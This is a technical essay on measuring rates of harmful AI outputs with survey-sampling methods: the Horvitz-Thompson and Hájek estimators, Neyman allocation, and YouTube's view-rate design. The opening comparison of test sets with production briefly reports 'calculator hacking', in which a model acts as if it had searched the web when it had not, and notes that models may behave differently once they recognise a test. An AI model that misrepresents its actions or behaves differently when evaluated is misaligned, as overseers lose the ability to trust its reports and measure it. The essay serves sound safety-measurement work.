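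The main comparison was with Challenging Prompts, the test set built from earlier models' failures. GPT-5.4 gave hateful answers to 5.7% of the hate prompts in this set, but only 39.0 of every 100,000 turns in production were hateful. The test rate was 146 times the production rate for GPT-5.4, about 118 times for GPT-5.2 and about 418 times for GPT-5.1, so even within one category, dividing by a constant would not reliably convert one rate to the other. OpenAI does divide the result of its gender bias test by 10 because, according to the GPT-5.4 card, it chose prompts "an order of magnitude more difficult than standard production traffic". That gives a usable rate only if the factor of 10 holds for each new model.

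A test set could still be useful if it showed whether a problem was growing or shrinking. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and four of those nine changed by at least 1.5 times between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Category | Production, per 100,000 turns | Simulation, per 100,000 turns | Challenging Prompts, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
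| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 0.9% → 3.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |

Across three successive releases, the nine categories had 13 changes of this size. Simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong. Without those three, Challenging Prompts got 7 out of 10. When the smaller changes were included, Simulation got 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts got 16.

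Selected prompts can also make it seem that a problem has gone away. Unsafe answers about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero on the Challenging Prompts, but in production the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns. To predict production rates from test scores, the study fitted a curve for each category using earlier models' results. For non-violent crime, the curve predicted 0.7 per 100,000, while simulation predicted 12.0. Simulation was more accurate than the fitted curves in six of nine categories. Its advantage was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the study does not treat this comparison as confirmatory because the team had corrected an error in the curves after seeing the outcomes.

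For GPT-5.4, simulation had no better an average score than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66), which takes much less work. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates had hardly changed between the models, and for those the previous rate was hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer for 8.

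Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

Prompt selection was not the main cause of this miss. To separate the possible causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to prompts from its own deployment. These replies should have matched production if the sampled prompts were the problem, but they did not in the categories with the largest errors. The simulated environment, including the tools available to the model, differed from the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A uniform sample removes the covariance between π and y,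 but it can't correct outcomes that would have differed in production.

The team has since made progress on simulating tools, using another language model to imitate their responses in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge labeled the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

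Challenging Prompts and production traffic also differ in ways other than selection, and the test scores themselves shift. In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the hate prompts, but in the GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later, GPT-5.2's figure was 7.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.7%, so anyone relying on the later card would have wrongly predicted that hate would fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI warns that it reports the latest versions of older models and that the scores vary somewhat. It also traced GPT-5.5's poor score for hate to translation requests that did not break its rules. The 146-fold gap therefore reflects differences in grading, model version and environment as well as selection.

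Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the deployment-simulation study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the production rate. The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which may be harder to recognise as tests than exam questions or coding puzzles because they come from real users.

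### Testing whether the weights matter

A team that has recorded its weights can test whether they are related to harm. DuMouchel and Duncan proposed the standard test in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples* (1981; journal version 1983). It compares the weighted and unweighted estimates, which should differ only by chance if the weights are unrelated to the outcome.

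For a simple rate, the test fits a straight line to the units' outcomes plotted against their weights. A slope clearly different from zero means the weighted and unweighted rates estimate different quantities. For a regression with several predictors, the analyst multiplies each predictor by the weight, adds these products to the model and uses an F-test to check whether they improve the fit. The paper assumes that selection does not depend directly on the outcome, an assumption that matters particularly for fitted models.

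Bollen, Biemer and colleagues (2016), in *Are survey weights needed?*, found that nearly all tests of whether weights are needed either compare weighted with unweighted coefficients or look for an association between the weights and the outcome, and that the two approaches are closely related. Testing matters because unnecessary weights make an estimate less precise without reducing its bias. Bollen and colleagues also found that researchers seldom run these tests and that questions about them remain open.

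In the million-conversation week, there are only two weights, so the test would compare the 20% harm rate among flagged conversations with the 0.05% rate among the rest. The 4,000 labels are more than enough to detect the difference.

The same test is nearly useless when harm is rarer. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 flagged conversations and 99 of the 990,000 others contain dangerous self-harm advice, for a true rate of 10.9 per 100,000. A sample of 2,000 from each group would contain, on average, 2 harmful conversations from the flagged group and 0.2 from the other, for a raw rate of 55 per 100,000, about five times the true rate. But a typical sample might have two harmful flagged conversations and no harmful unflagged ones. If the groups were equally harmful, two harmful conversations would still both come from the same group half the time.

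To reject at the 5% level, an exact test would need at least six harmful cases in one group and none in the other, which would happen in fewer than 2% of samples. The slope test would reject in about 10% of samples, but its p-values are unreliable with so few cases. With too few harmful cases to detect the bias, the team would usually fail to reject and might wrongly conclude that it could drop the weights.

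A developer that knows its weights has little reason to test whether it should use them for a plain harm rate. DuMouchel and Duncan were addressing a dispute about regression, and they considered weighting "clearly necessary" for a population mean when the strata differ systematically. A flagging classifier is meant to create groups with different harm rates. The test also cannot detect selection that the weights leave out. If users tend to delete their worst conversations before the sample is drawn, the estimated harm rate can be biased even when it doesn't vary with the weights.

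## The Horvitz-Thompson estimator and its ratio form

In the million-conversation week, the developer multiplied each harmful case by its design weight and added up the results. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general form of this calculation for samples that never draw the same unit twice. Their estimate of the number of harmful units in a log is

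Ŷ = sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled units,

and Ŷ/N is the estimated harm rate. Narain had published on the same problem in 1951, so some statisticians put his name first, as in *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014).

### Why the estimate is right on average

The proof takes four steps. As before, Rᵢ is 1 for sampled units and 0 for the rest. Units outside the sample add nothing, so the sum over the sample is also a sum over the whole log:

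Ŷ = Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ.

The outcomes yᵢ are fixed facts about the log and the sampling code fixes each πᵢ, so only the Rᵢ change from one draw to the next. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the terms depend on each other. (They usually do, since picking one conversation leaves fewer places for the rest.) Writing E for the average over repeated draws,

E(Ŷ) = Σ E(Rᵢ) yᵢ/πᵢ.

Rᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so E(Rᵢ) = πᵢ. This cancels the πᵢ in the denominator and leaves Σyᵢ, the true number of harmful units.

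The three-conversation log illustrates the proof. The design draws two of the conversations A, B and C, whose inclusion probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Suppose A and C are harmful, so the true rate is 66.7%.

| Sample | Probability | Estimated harmful conversations | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 41.7% |
| A and C | 0.3 | 1/0.8 + 1/0.5 = 3.25 | 108.3% |
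| B and C | 0.2 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 66.7% |

The average estimate is 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 3.25 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, which is the true total. But a team that drew A and C would report 3.25 harmful conversations, more than the three conversations in the log.

The proof doesn't depend on how harm arises, so the estimate is unbiased even if harmful conversations cluster in a few users or topics. It also stays unbiased if the classifier that set the probabilities is poor, although a poor classifier makes it noisier.

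The proof assumes that every unit has a positive inclusion probability and that the πᵢ in the formula are the true ones. If some units can never enter the sample, the estimate omits their harm in every draw. If the team divides by other numbers pᵢ, the estimate averages Σ(πᵢ/pᵢ)yᵢ instead of Σyᵢ. Suppose a fault in the labelling queue silently discards half of the flagged conversations at random, and the team still gives the rest a weight of 5 when it should be 10. The estimate for the million-conversation week would then average 1,000 + 495 = 1,495 harmful conversations, which is 40% too low.

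This mistake is easy to make. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2021), an R tutorial, makes it in two of its four examples, where the code draws the sample with one set of probabilities and divides by another. In one of them, ten estimates averaged 16.3 million when the true total was 60,436.

For a stratified log, the estimator reduces to a familiar average. If stratum h holds N_h units and the team labels n_h of them at random, each has π = n_h/N_h. The harmful cases found in the stratum, multiplied by N_h/n_h and divided by N, come to

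(N_h/N) × (share of the stratum's labelled units that are harmful).

Adding these up over the strata gives the average of the strata's harm rates, weighted by each stratum's share of traffic. This calculation gave the 0.2495% figure for the flagged and unflagged groups combined.

### Drawing with replacement

Surveys began using unequal selection probabilities slightly before the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, with a different estimator. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (2009) credits the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, whose 1943 method draws units one at a time and puts each one back before the next draw. Penn State's course notes, *Unequal Probability Sampling*, present the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator for sampling with replacement and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator for sampling with or without replacement.

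If every draw picks unit i with probability pᵢ, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate from n draws is

(1/n) × sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the draws.

A unit drawn three times counts three times. Each draw gives an unbiased estimate yᵢ/pᵢ of the total, because Σpᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ = Σyᵢ, so the mean of n draws is also unbiased.

Horvitz-Thompson divides by a conversation's inclusion probability, the chance that it is drawn at all, whereas Hansen-Hurwitz divides by the expected number of times it is drawn. Suppose a team makes 4,000 draws, and one very suspicious conversation has a 0.1% chance of selection on each. It will be drawn four times on average, and its inclusion probability is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 98.2%. Hansen-Hurwitz counts each appearance as a quarter of a conversation, while Horvitz-Thompson counts the conversation once, with a weight of 1.02. A team that gave every appearance a weight of 1.02 would count the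 conversation about four times on average.

Drawing with replacement simplifies the variance formula because the draws are independent. But repeats use up draws without adding new labels, and they fall mostly on conversations with high selection probabilities.

### The variance depends on pairs

Without replacement, the variance depends on the *joint inclusion probability* πᵢⱼ, the chance that units i and j both enter the sample. The covariance of Rᵢ and Rⱼ is πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ, so

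Var(Ŷ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ),

where πᵢᵢ means πᵢ. Harmless units drop out because their y is zero. In the three-conversation log, A contributes 0.25, C contributes 1, and the pair contributes −0.5 because A and C appear together less often than they would if the design selected them independently. The variance is therefore 0.75, for a standard deviation of 0.87 harmful conversations.

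If the sample size is fixed, the same variance has another form, which Sen and, separately, Yates and Grundy published in 1953:

Var(Ŷ) = sum over all pairs of (πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ − yⱼ/πⱼ)².

For the three pairs this gives 0.094 + 0.056 + 0.6, again 0.75. A good design would keep yᵢ/πᵢ close to equal across units, because if it were the same for every unit, each bracket would be zero and every sample would give the right answer.

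To estimate the variance from one sample, the analyst divides the term for each sampled pair by that pair's πᵢⱼ. This applies Horvitz-Thompson weighting to pairs, so every pair must have a positive chance of being sampled together.

A systematic sample does not meet that requirement. Suppose the sampler picks a random starting point among the first hundred conversations and then takes every hundredth one. Every conversation has π = 1/100, so the estimated harm rate is unbiased. But two conversations can appear together only if their positions differ by a multiple of 100, so πᵢⱼ is zero for all other pairs. The variance formulas still hold, but no unbiased estimate of the variance exists.

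A systematic sample can be badly wrong even when its estimated error is zero. Suppose a team samples every hundredth conversation, and an automated script makes exactly every hundredth conversation harmful. Ninety-nine of the hundred possible starting points give a harm rate of 0% and the other gives 100%, which average to the true rate of 1%. All the labels in any one sample agree, so an analyst who treated it as a simple random sample would calculate an error of zero. Real logs are less regular, though scheduled jobs leave patterns in them. Systematic sampling can also improve precision. If the team first sorts the log by risk score, the sample spreads evenly over high and low scores, and the formula for simple random sampling tends to overstate the error.

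When all conversations have equal chances of selection, shuffling the log first removes the problem because the result is a simple random sample. For unequal chances, *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* (Hartley and Rao, 1962) derives the variance of systematic selection from a randomly ordered list. Strief and Meeden note in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that joint probabilities can still be impossible to compute in practice. But Brewer and Donadio (2003) showed in *The High Entropy Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator* that the variance depends almost entirely on the single-unit πᵢ when a design has high entropy, meaning roughly that it selects as randomly as those πᵢ allow.

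The simplest method for a logging system is to sample each conversation independently, by comparing a fresh random number with its πᵢ. Then πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ, so the terms for pairs vanish and the variance is the sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over the harmful conversations. But the sample size then varies from draw to draw, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator performs poorly when it does.

### Basu's elephants

The statistician Debabrata Basu thought his colleagues valued unbiasedness too highly. In *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling, Part One* (1971), he tells of a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. An elephant called Sambo was of average weight three years ago, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

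The circus statistician objects that this would be biased. They compromise on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99/100 chance and each of the other 49 elephants has a 1/4900 chance. The draw picks Sambo, and the owner is happy until the statistician tells him that the proper estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99. The statistician loses his job, because if the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been Jumbo's weight times 4,900.

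Basu gave no weights, but suppose Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo 6 and the whole herd 200. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the herd is 4.04 tonnes. If it picks Jumbo, the estimate is 29,400 tonnes. The average over all possible draws is exactly 200 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), a commentary by Alan Welsh, describes the estimate as far from the true weight "in every possible sample".

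The same thing can happen with a log. Suppose the developer in the million-conversation week trusts its classifier so much that it labels 2,000 flagged conversations and only 10 unflagged ones. Each unflagged conversation then has a weight of 99,000. In about 199 samples out of 200, none of the ten is harmful and the estimate is close to 2,000 harmful conversations, or 0.2%. In the other one, one of the ten is harmful and the estimate is about 101,000, or 10.1%. The average is still the true 2,495, but a sample would give an estimate near that only if its flagged conversations happened to include an unusually high number of harmful ones.

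The essay provoked a discussion, which DasGupta (2011) reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*. J. C. Koop blamed the statistician's choice of selection probabilities. If these had been proportional to the elephants' old weights, and the elephants had all grown by the same percentage, the estimator would have given the correct total whichever elephant was drawn. Basu asked what Koop would do if growth had not been proportional, for example because Jumbo had been on hunger strike for ten days.

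The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek kept the strange probabilities and changed the estimator. If Aᵢ is each elephant's old weight, he proposed

(sum of Aᵢ over the whole herd) × (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sample) / (sum of Aᵢ/πᵢ over the sample),

which, he wrote, "would save the statistician's circus job". Suppose every elephant weighed 90% as much three years ago, so that the herd weighed 180 tonnes, Sambo 3.6 and Jumbo 5.4. With a single elephant the πᵢ cancel. Sambo gives 180 × 4/3.6 = 200 tonnes and Jumbo gives 180 × 6/5.4, also 200. Basu saw no particular merit in this, because a surveyor who knows that the elephants grew in proportion could use an ordinary ratio and leave the selection probabilities out altogether.

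### The Hájek estimator

If there are no old weights to use, every Aᵢ can be set to 1. Dividing by N then gives what statisticians now call the Hájek estimator of a rate:

(sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sample) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over the sample).

The denominator, the sum of the design weights, estimates N. The estimator is an ordinary weighted average, so an estimated harm rate always lies between 0% and 100%. In Basu's circus, it estimates the average elephant at 4 tonnes if the draw picks Sambo and 6 if it picks Jumbo. The corresponding estimates for the herd are 200 and 300 tonnes, and the second is wrong but not absurd.

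Dividing by an estimate of N can be more accurate than dividing by the true N, even when the developer can look it up, because the errors in the numerator and denominator tend to cancel. Suppose a strict classifier has picked out 1,000 conversations, of which 950 are harmful, and the sampling code keeps each one independently with probability 10%. The expected sample size is 100, but one draw might keep 115 conversations, 109 of them harmful. The Horvitz-Thompson rate is then 109 × 10/1,000 = 109%, while the Hájek rate is 109/115 = 94.8%. Another draw might keep 85, of which 81 are harmful, for rates of 81% and 95.3%. More than a quarter of draws would give a Horvitz-Thompson rate above 100%. The Horvitz-Thompson rate has a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with about 2.1 for the Hájek rate.

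The Hájek estimator has a small bias, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In the three-conversation log, the Hájek rates are 46.7% for A and B, 100% for A and C, and 58.3% for B and C. Their average is 65%, not the true 66.7%. Even so, their root-mean-square error is 23 points, compared with 29 for Horvitz-Thompson.

The bias has an exact formula. Write r̂ for the Hájek rate, r for the true one and N̂ for the sum of the weights. Then r̂ × N̂ is the Horvitz-Thompson total, which averages rN, and N̂ averages N. The covariance of r̂ and N̂ is therefore rN − E(r̂)N, and rearranging gives

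E(r̂) − r = −Cov(r̂, N̂)/N.

If the weights always add up to N, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. Otherwise, the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows. *Worth Weighting* (2017) gives the bias as on the order of one over the expected sample size when the design selects units independently. Random error usually shrinks more slowly, as one over the square root of the sample size, so with thousands of labels and moderate weights the bias is negligible compared with random error.

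The Hájek estimator is also the only one of the two that works when nobody knows N. Suppose reviewers note which conversations concern medical advice, something the log doesn't record. Among the 2,000 flagged conversations they find 100 medical ones, 30 of them harmful, and among the 2,000 unflagged ones they find 200, none harmful. The estimated harm rate for medical conversations is

(30 × 5) / (100 × 5 + 200 × 495) = 150/99,500 = 0.15%.

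The raw share would be 30/300, or 10%.

### When Horvitz-Thompson is better

*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) says that the Hájek estimator generally, but not always, has a smaller variance than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Datta and Polson's *Inverse Probability Weighting* (2026), following a standard textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman, lists three situations that favour the Hájek estimator: the outcomes are all close to their mean, the sample size varies, or units with large outcomes have small inclusion probabilities.

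Harm measurement usually meets only the second of these conditions, and only if the design selects conversations independently. Sampling based on a classifier gives harmful conversations large inclusion probabilities, which is the opposite of the third condition. The first condition matters less as outcomes become rarer, because a random excess of sampled conversations adds very few harmful ones. In Datta and Polson's simulations, the mean squared error of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator was 4.3 times that of the Hájek estimator when the outcome had a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and 1.6 times when the probability was between 0.1 and 0.4. For a harm rate of 0.25% and equal inclusion probabilities, the standard deviations of the two estimates would differ by about 0.1% in relative terms.

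With unequal selection probabilities, Horvitz-Thompson can have a smaller standard deviation than Hájek. If the code in the million-conversation week independently kept each flagged conversation with probability 1/5 and each unflagged one with probability 1/495, the standard deviation would be 0.0503 percentage points for Horvitz-Thompson and 0.0504 for Hájek, a negligible difference.

The gap is larger when the classifier is better. Suppose a log holds 10,000 conversations, and the team labels all 100 flagged ones and finds 60 harmful. It samples each of the other 9,900 with probability 1%, and none of them is harmful. Horvitz-Thompson gives 60/10,000 = 0.6% in every draw, which is the true rate. The Hájek estimator introduces an error because it divides by the sum of the weights, which depends on how many unflagged conversations are drawn. With 89 of them the weights add up to 9,000 and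 the rate is 0.67%, and with 109 they add up to 11,000 and the rate is 0.55%.

A team can avoid choosing between the two estimators by drawing a fixed number of conversations at random from each stratum. The weights then add up to exactly N in every sample, so both estimators give the same overall rate. The ratio form therefore can't improve the estimate for the developer who labelled only ten unflagged conversations. That estimate would still be about 10.1% once in 200 samples, and only less extreme sampling probabilities would help.

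For designs with a varying sample size, Datta and Polson describe a method by Khan and Ugander that divides by a mixture of N and the sum of the weights, using the data to set the proportions. In large samples, its variance is lower than that of either the Horvitz-Thompson estimator or its ratio form.

### What unbiasedness is worth for a single sample

Basu's underlying objection extends beyond badly chosen probabilities. Unbiasedness describes the average over all the samples the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. Basu proposed judging an estimate by splitting it into the total for the units already seen and an implied guess about the rest. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate implies that the other 49 elephants weigh 40 kilograms in total if the draw picks Sambo, and 600 tonnes each if it picks Jumbo. Basu said such estimates lack "face validity".

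Sensible designs can also fail this test. In the million-conversation week with 2,000 labels from each group, about 37% of samples contain no harmful unflagged conversation. In those samples, the estimate implies that none of the 988,000 unread, unflagged conversations is harmful. The developer has no good reason to believe that, even though the estimator is unbiased.

Basu supported this with an argument from likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible state of the world. Every possible log that agrees with the observed labels has the same likelihood, the chance of drawing that sample, and every other log has likelihood zero. The labels therefore give no reason to prefer one guess about the unread conversations over another, and the inclusion probabilities make no difference. On Basu's view, the surveyor has to base the guess on what they already know.

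Hájek accepted the mathematics but at first concluded the opposite, that a principle with such consequences must be wrong for surveys. He then decided that both of them had been mistaken, because surveyors choose selection probabilities using the same background facts that shaped the outcomes, so the probabilities are relevant to the outcomes. This is certainly true of conversation logs, where conversations that look harmful to the classifier are given a higher chance of selection.

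An example by Robins and Ritov supports the design-based side. In it, a population contains far more kinds of unit than the sample can cover, each with its own unknown harm rate and known chance of selection. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) explains that the selection probabilities drop out of the likelihood, yet the Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses them and works well, while a good Bayesian estimator is harder to find. Datta and Polson tested a simple Bayesian estimator that comes close to the raw share of harmful cases. It had the smallest error when selection was unrelated to the outcome, but it was biased upwards when units more likely to have the outcome were also more likely to be selected, as in a flagged sample. An estimator that grouped units with similar inclusion probabilities and then weighted them did better in that case. A model can therefore beat plain weighting,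 but in a flagged sample it must account for the selection probabilities.

A developer is also more likely than the circus owner to draw repeated samples. A team that measures the same harm every week draws 52 samples a year. If its weekly estimates are unbiased and equally precise, the error of their average is about a seventh of the error in a single week. Averaging would not reduce a bias that was the same every week.

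Random selection matters even more when someone other than the person who needs the answer picks the units. Basu conceded that if the owner had to let the trainer choose three elephants, the trainer might name the ones that had been refusing to eat, and the owner couldn't interpret their weights. Basu advised telling the trainer to choose at random, because "it is easier to trust a known devil than an unknown saint". An outside auditor who depends on a developer for conversations has the same problem as the owner.

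Basu's essay also contains a way to use prior knowledge without giving up unbiasedness. Before the draw, the surveyor writes down a guess aᵢ for every unit, and the estimate is

(sum of aᵢ over the whole population) + (sum of (yᵢ − aᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample).

The second part corrects the guesses by applying Horvitz-Thompson to their errors, so the estimated total is right on average however bad the guesses are. A developer could use its classifier's estimated probability of harm as the guess aᵢ. With the old weights as guesses, the estimate for the herd becomes 180.4 tonnes if the draw picks Sambo, which is far better than 4.04 tonnes. If the draw picks Jumbo, the estimate is still 3,120 tonnes, because the guess was 0.6 tonnes too low and the estimator multiplies this error by 4,900.

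## Choosing selection probabilities with a risk score

Horvitz-Thompson weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate as long as every inclusion probability is known and none is zero, so a developer can choose the probabilities that make the estimate most precise. In the million-conversation week, 4,000 labels from a uniform sample would estimate the harm rate of 0.25% with a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) of 0.079 percentage points. Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged conversations lowers the standard error to 0.050 points, and the best split lowers it to 0.041. A uniform sample would need about 14,600 labels to match the best split.

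### Neyman allocation

Suppose stratum h holds a share Wₕ of the log, and the standard deviation of its outcomes is σₕ. For a stratum with harm rate pₕ, σₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), which is largest when half the conversations are harmful. If the team labels nₕ conversations at random from each stratum, the variance of the weighted harm rate is

sum over strata of Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ.

(A correction for labelling a large part of a stratum is too small to matter here.) One more label in stratum h lowers this variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If an extra label were worth more in one stratum than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving a label there. Under the best allocation, an extra label is therefore worth the same everywhere, which means that Wₕσₕ/nₕ is the same in every stratum. Since the nₕ add up to the total number of labels n, and Wₕ is proportional to the stratum's size Nₕ,

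nₕ = n × Nₕσₕ / (sum of Nσ over all strata).

*Neyman allocation* assigns more labels to a stratum if it is larger or if its outcomes are more mixed. It is named after Jerzy Neyman, who published on it in 1934.

In the million-conversation week, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for flagged conversations and √(0.0005 × 0.9995) = 0.0224 for unflagged ones. Multiplying each σ by its group's size gives 4,000 and about 22,130. The unflagged group therefore gets 84.7% of the labels, or 3,388, and the flagged group gets 612.

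| Labels: flagged / unflagged | Harmful cases expected | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 3,960 (uniform, on average) | 10 | 0.079 |
| 612 / 3,388 (Neyman) | 124 | 0.041 |
| 2,000 / 2,000 | 401 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 / 1,000 | 601 | 0.070 |
| 3,600 / 400 | 720 | 0.111 |

Oversampling flagged conversations too heavily wastes labels. The last design in the table finds 72 times as many harmful conversations as a uniform sample but estimates the harm rate less precisely. Any design that labels fewer than about 800 unflagged conversations is also less precise than a uniform sample.

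This is because nearly all the uncertainty is about harm that the classifier missed. With an even split, the unflagged group accounts for 97% of the variance, and an extra label there reduces the variance about 31 times as much as an extra label in the flagged group. Labeling all 10,000 flagged conversations while keeping the unflagged sample the same would lower the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.049 points.

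The harm that the classifier misses also limits how many labels any two-group design can save. Even if the flagged group needed no labels, the variance from the unflagged group would be about the rate of missed harm divided by n, compared with about the whole harm rate divided by n for a uniform sample. This classifier misses a fifth of the harm, so a two-group design can cut the number of labels by a factor of at most about five. Neyman allocation cuts it by a factor of 3.6.

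A team might still choose the even split if it wants the harmful conversations for another purpose, such as studying how the model fails. It would get 401 of them instead of 124, but its estimate of the rate would be somewhat less precise.

### The square-root rule

When harm is rare, σ is close to the square root of the harm rate, so a conversation's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) derived this rule for YouTube, where uniform samples often contained no violations of the rarer policies. In the million-conversation week, flagged conversations are 400 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, so they should be about 20 times as likely to be selected (the exact Neyman figure is 18). The even split makes them 99 times as likely to be selected.

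The rule changes slightly if the team calculates a rate within each stratum and combines the rates by share of traffic, which Liu calls post-stratification. The best selection probability is then highest for items that are 50% likely to be harmful, because a group in which nearly everything is harmful needs few labels. The difference is minor for rare harms. Post-stratification also helps when some reviews are unfinished. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the missing labels will mostly be for low-scoring items, and dividing the weighted total by the number of finished reviews can bias the rate. Calculating rates within strata avoids this bias if harmful and harmless items with the same score are equally likely to be missing labels.

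A risk score often differs from the probability that an output is harmful. Developers commonly train classifiers on data with extra harmful examples, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a much lower chance of harm. Liu recommends estimating the true chance at each score from past labels, weighted to account for how the team sampled them. But if past samples contained no harmful items in some range of low scores, the estimated rate there is zero. The selection rule would then never sample that range again, and the estimate would miss any harm in it.

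The remedy is to draw a fraction λ of the sample uniformly and the rest by score, a method called *defensive importance sampling*. No item's weight can then exceed 1/λ times its weight in a fully uniform sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With 4,000 labels and a λ of 0.25, no conversation in the million-conversation week could have a design weight above 1,000. In the extreme design, which labeled only ten unflagged conversations, each of those ten had a weight of 99,000.

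With score-based sampling and post-stratification, YouTube more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and narrowed its confidence intervals by over 30%. A uniform sample would need about twice as many labels to match that precision.

### Estimating the harm rates in advance

Neyman allocation depends on the harm rate in each stratum, which the developer is trying to measure. But a rough guess is enough. If the developer thought that 0.01% of unflagged conversations were harmful, a fifth of the true rate, it would label 2,849 of them instead of 3,388, and the standard error would be 0.043 percentage points instead of 0.041.

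One way to get a guess is to label a small pilot sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report both recall (the share of violations that moderation catches) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct). To calculate recall, a platform has to estimate how many violations are among the posts it left up.

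They simulated the task by running a simple keyword filter on about 1.7 million news-site comments that human annotators had already labelled for toxicity. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, because most comments are harmless, but it caught only a third of the toxic ones. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic. They aimed to estimate this rate to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence, using as few labels as possible.

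A uniform sample needed 2,247 labels. The stratified method needed about 940, including the pilot. It used a language model's scores to sort the comments into eight strata of equal size, took 50 pilot labels from each, then allocated the rest by Neyman's formula. With scores from a much simpler classifier based on single words, it needed 1,242. With strata and allocations based on the true labels, which no real team would have, 353 would have been enough. Adding more strata eventually made the method worse because each one needed pilot labels.

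Wei and colleagues also used the method to estimate the rate of personal attacks in six Reddit forums. It reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though the classifier had been trained on a different forum.

Between 1.5% and 7% of the Reddit comments were personal attacks, far above most harm rates for AI models, and small pilots work less well when harm is rarer. If the developer labelled 50 unflagged conversations from the million-conversation week, it would have a 98% chance of finding no harmful ones. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the group would get no further labels. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to each pilot. But the estimated rate for unflagged conversations would then be 1/52, or 1.9%, nearly 40 times the true rate. The formula would typically leave only about 117 labels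 for the flagged group, and the standard error would be 0.051 points, no better than with the even split. A team that measures harm every week can do better by using its earlier labels.

### YouTube's five strata

YouTube uses earlier labels in this way to measure its Violative View Rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* defines the rate as the share of video views, excluding spam, that go to videos breaking the site's rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and funded, describes the design.

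YouTube divided views into five strata. Four were bands of a classifier's risk score, and the fifth was for videos without a score, such as new uploads. Every day, the company sampled thousands of views and had people review the videos. It reset the number of labels in each stratum daily, based on the stratum's violation rates over the previous 90 days. If violations became more common among low-scoring videos, later samples would include more of those videos. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider a shorter window, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average could be out of date when rates change quickly.

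He illustrated the method with an invented day of 4,000 labels. The allocation follows Neyman's formula:

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Labels | Violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
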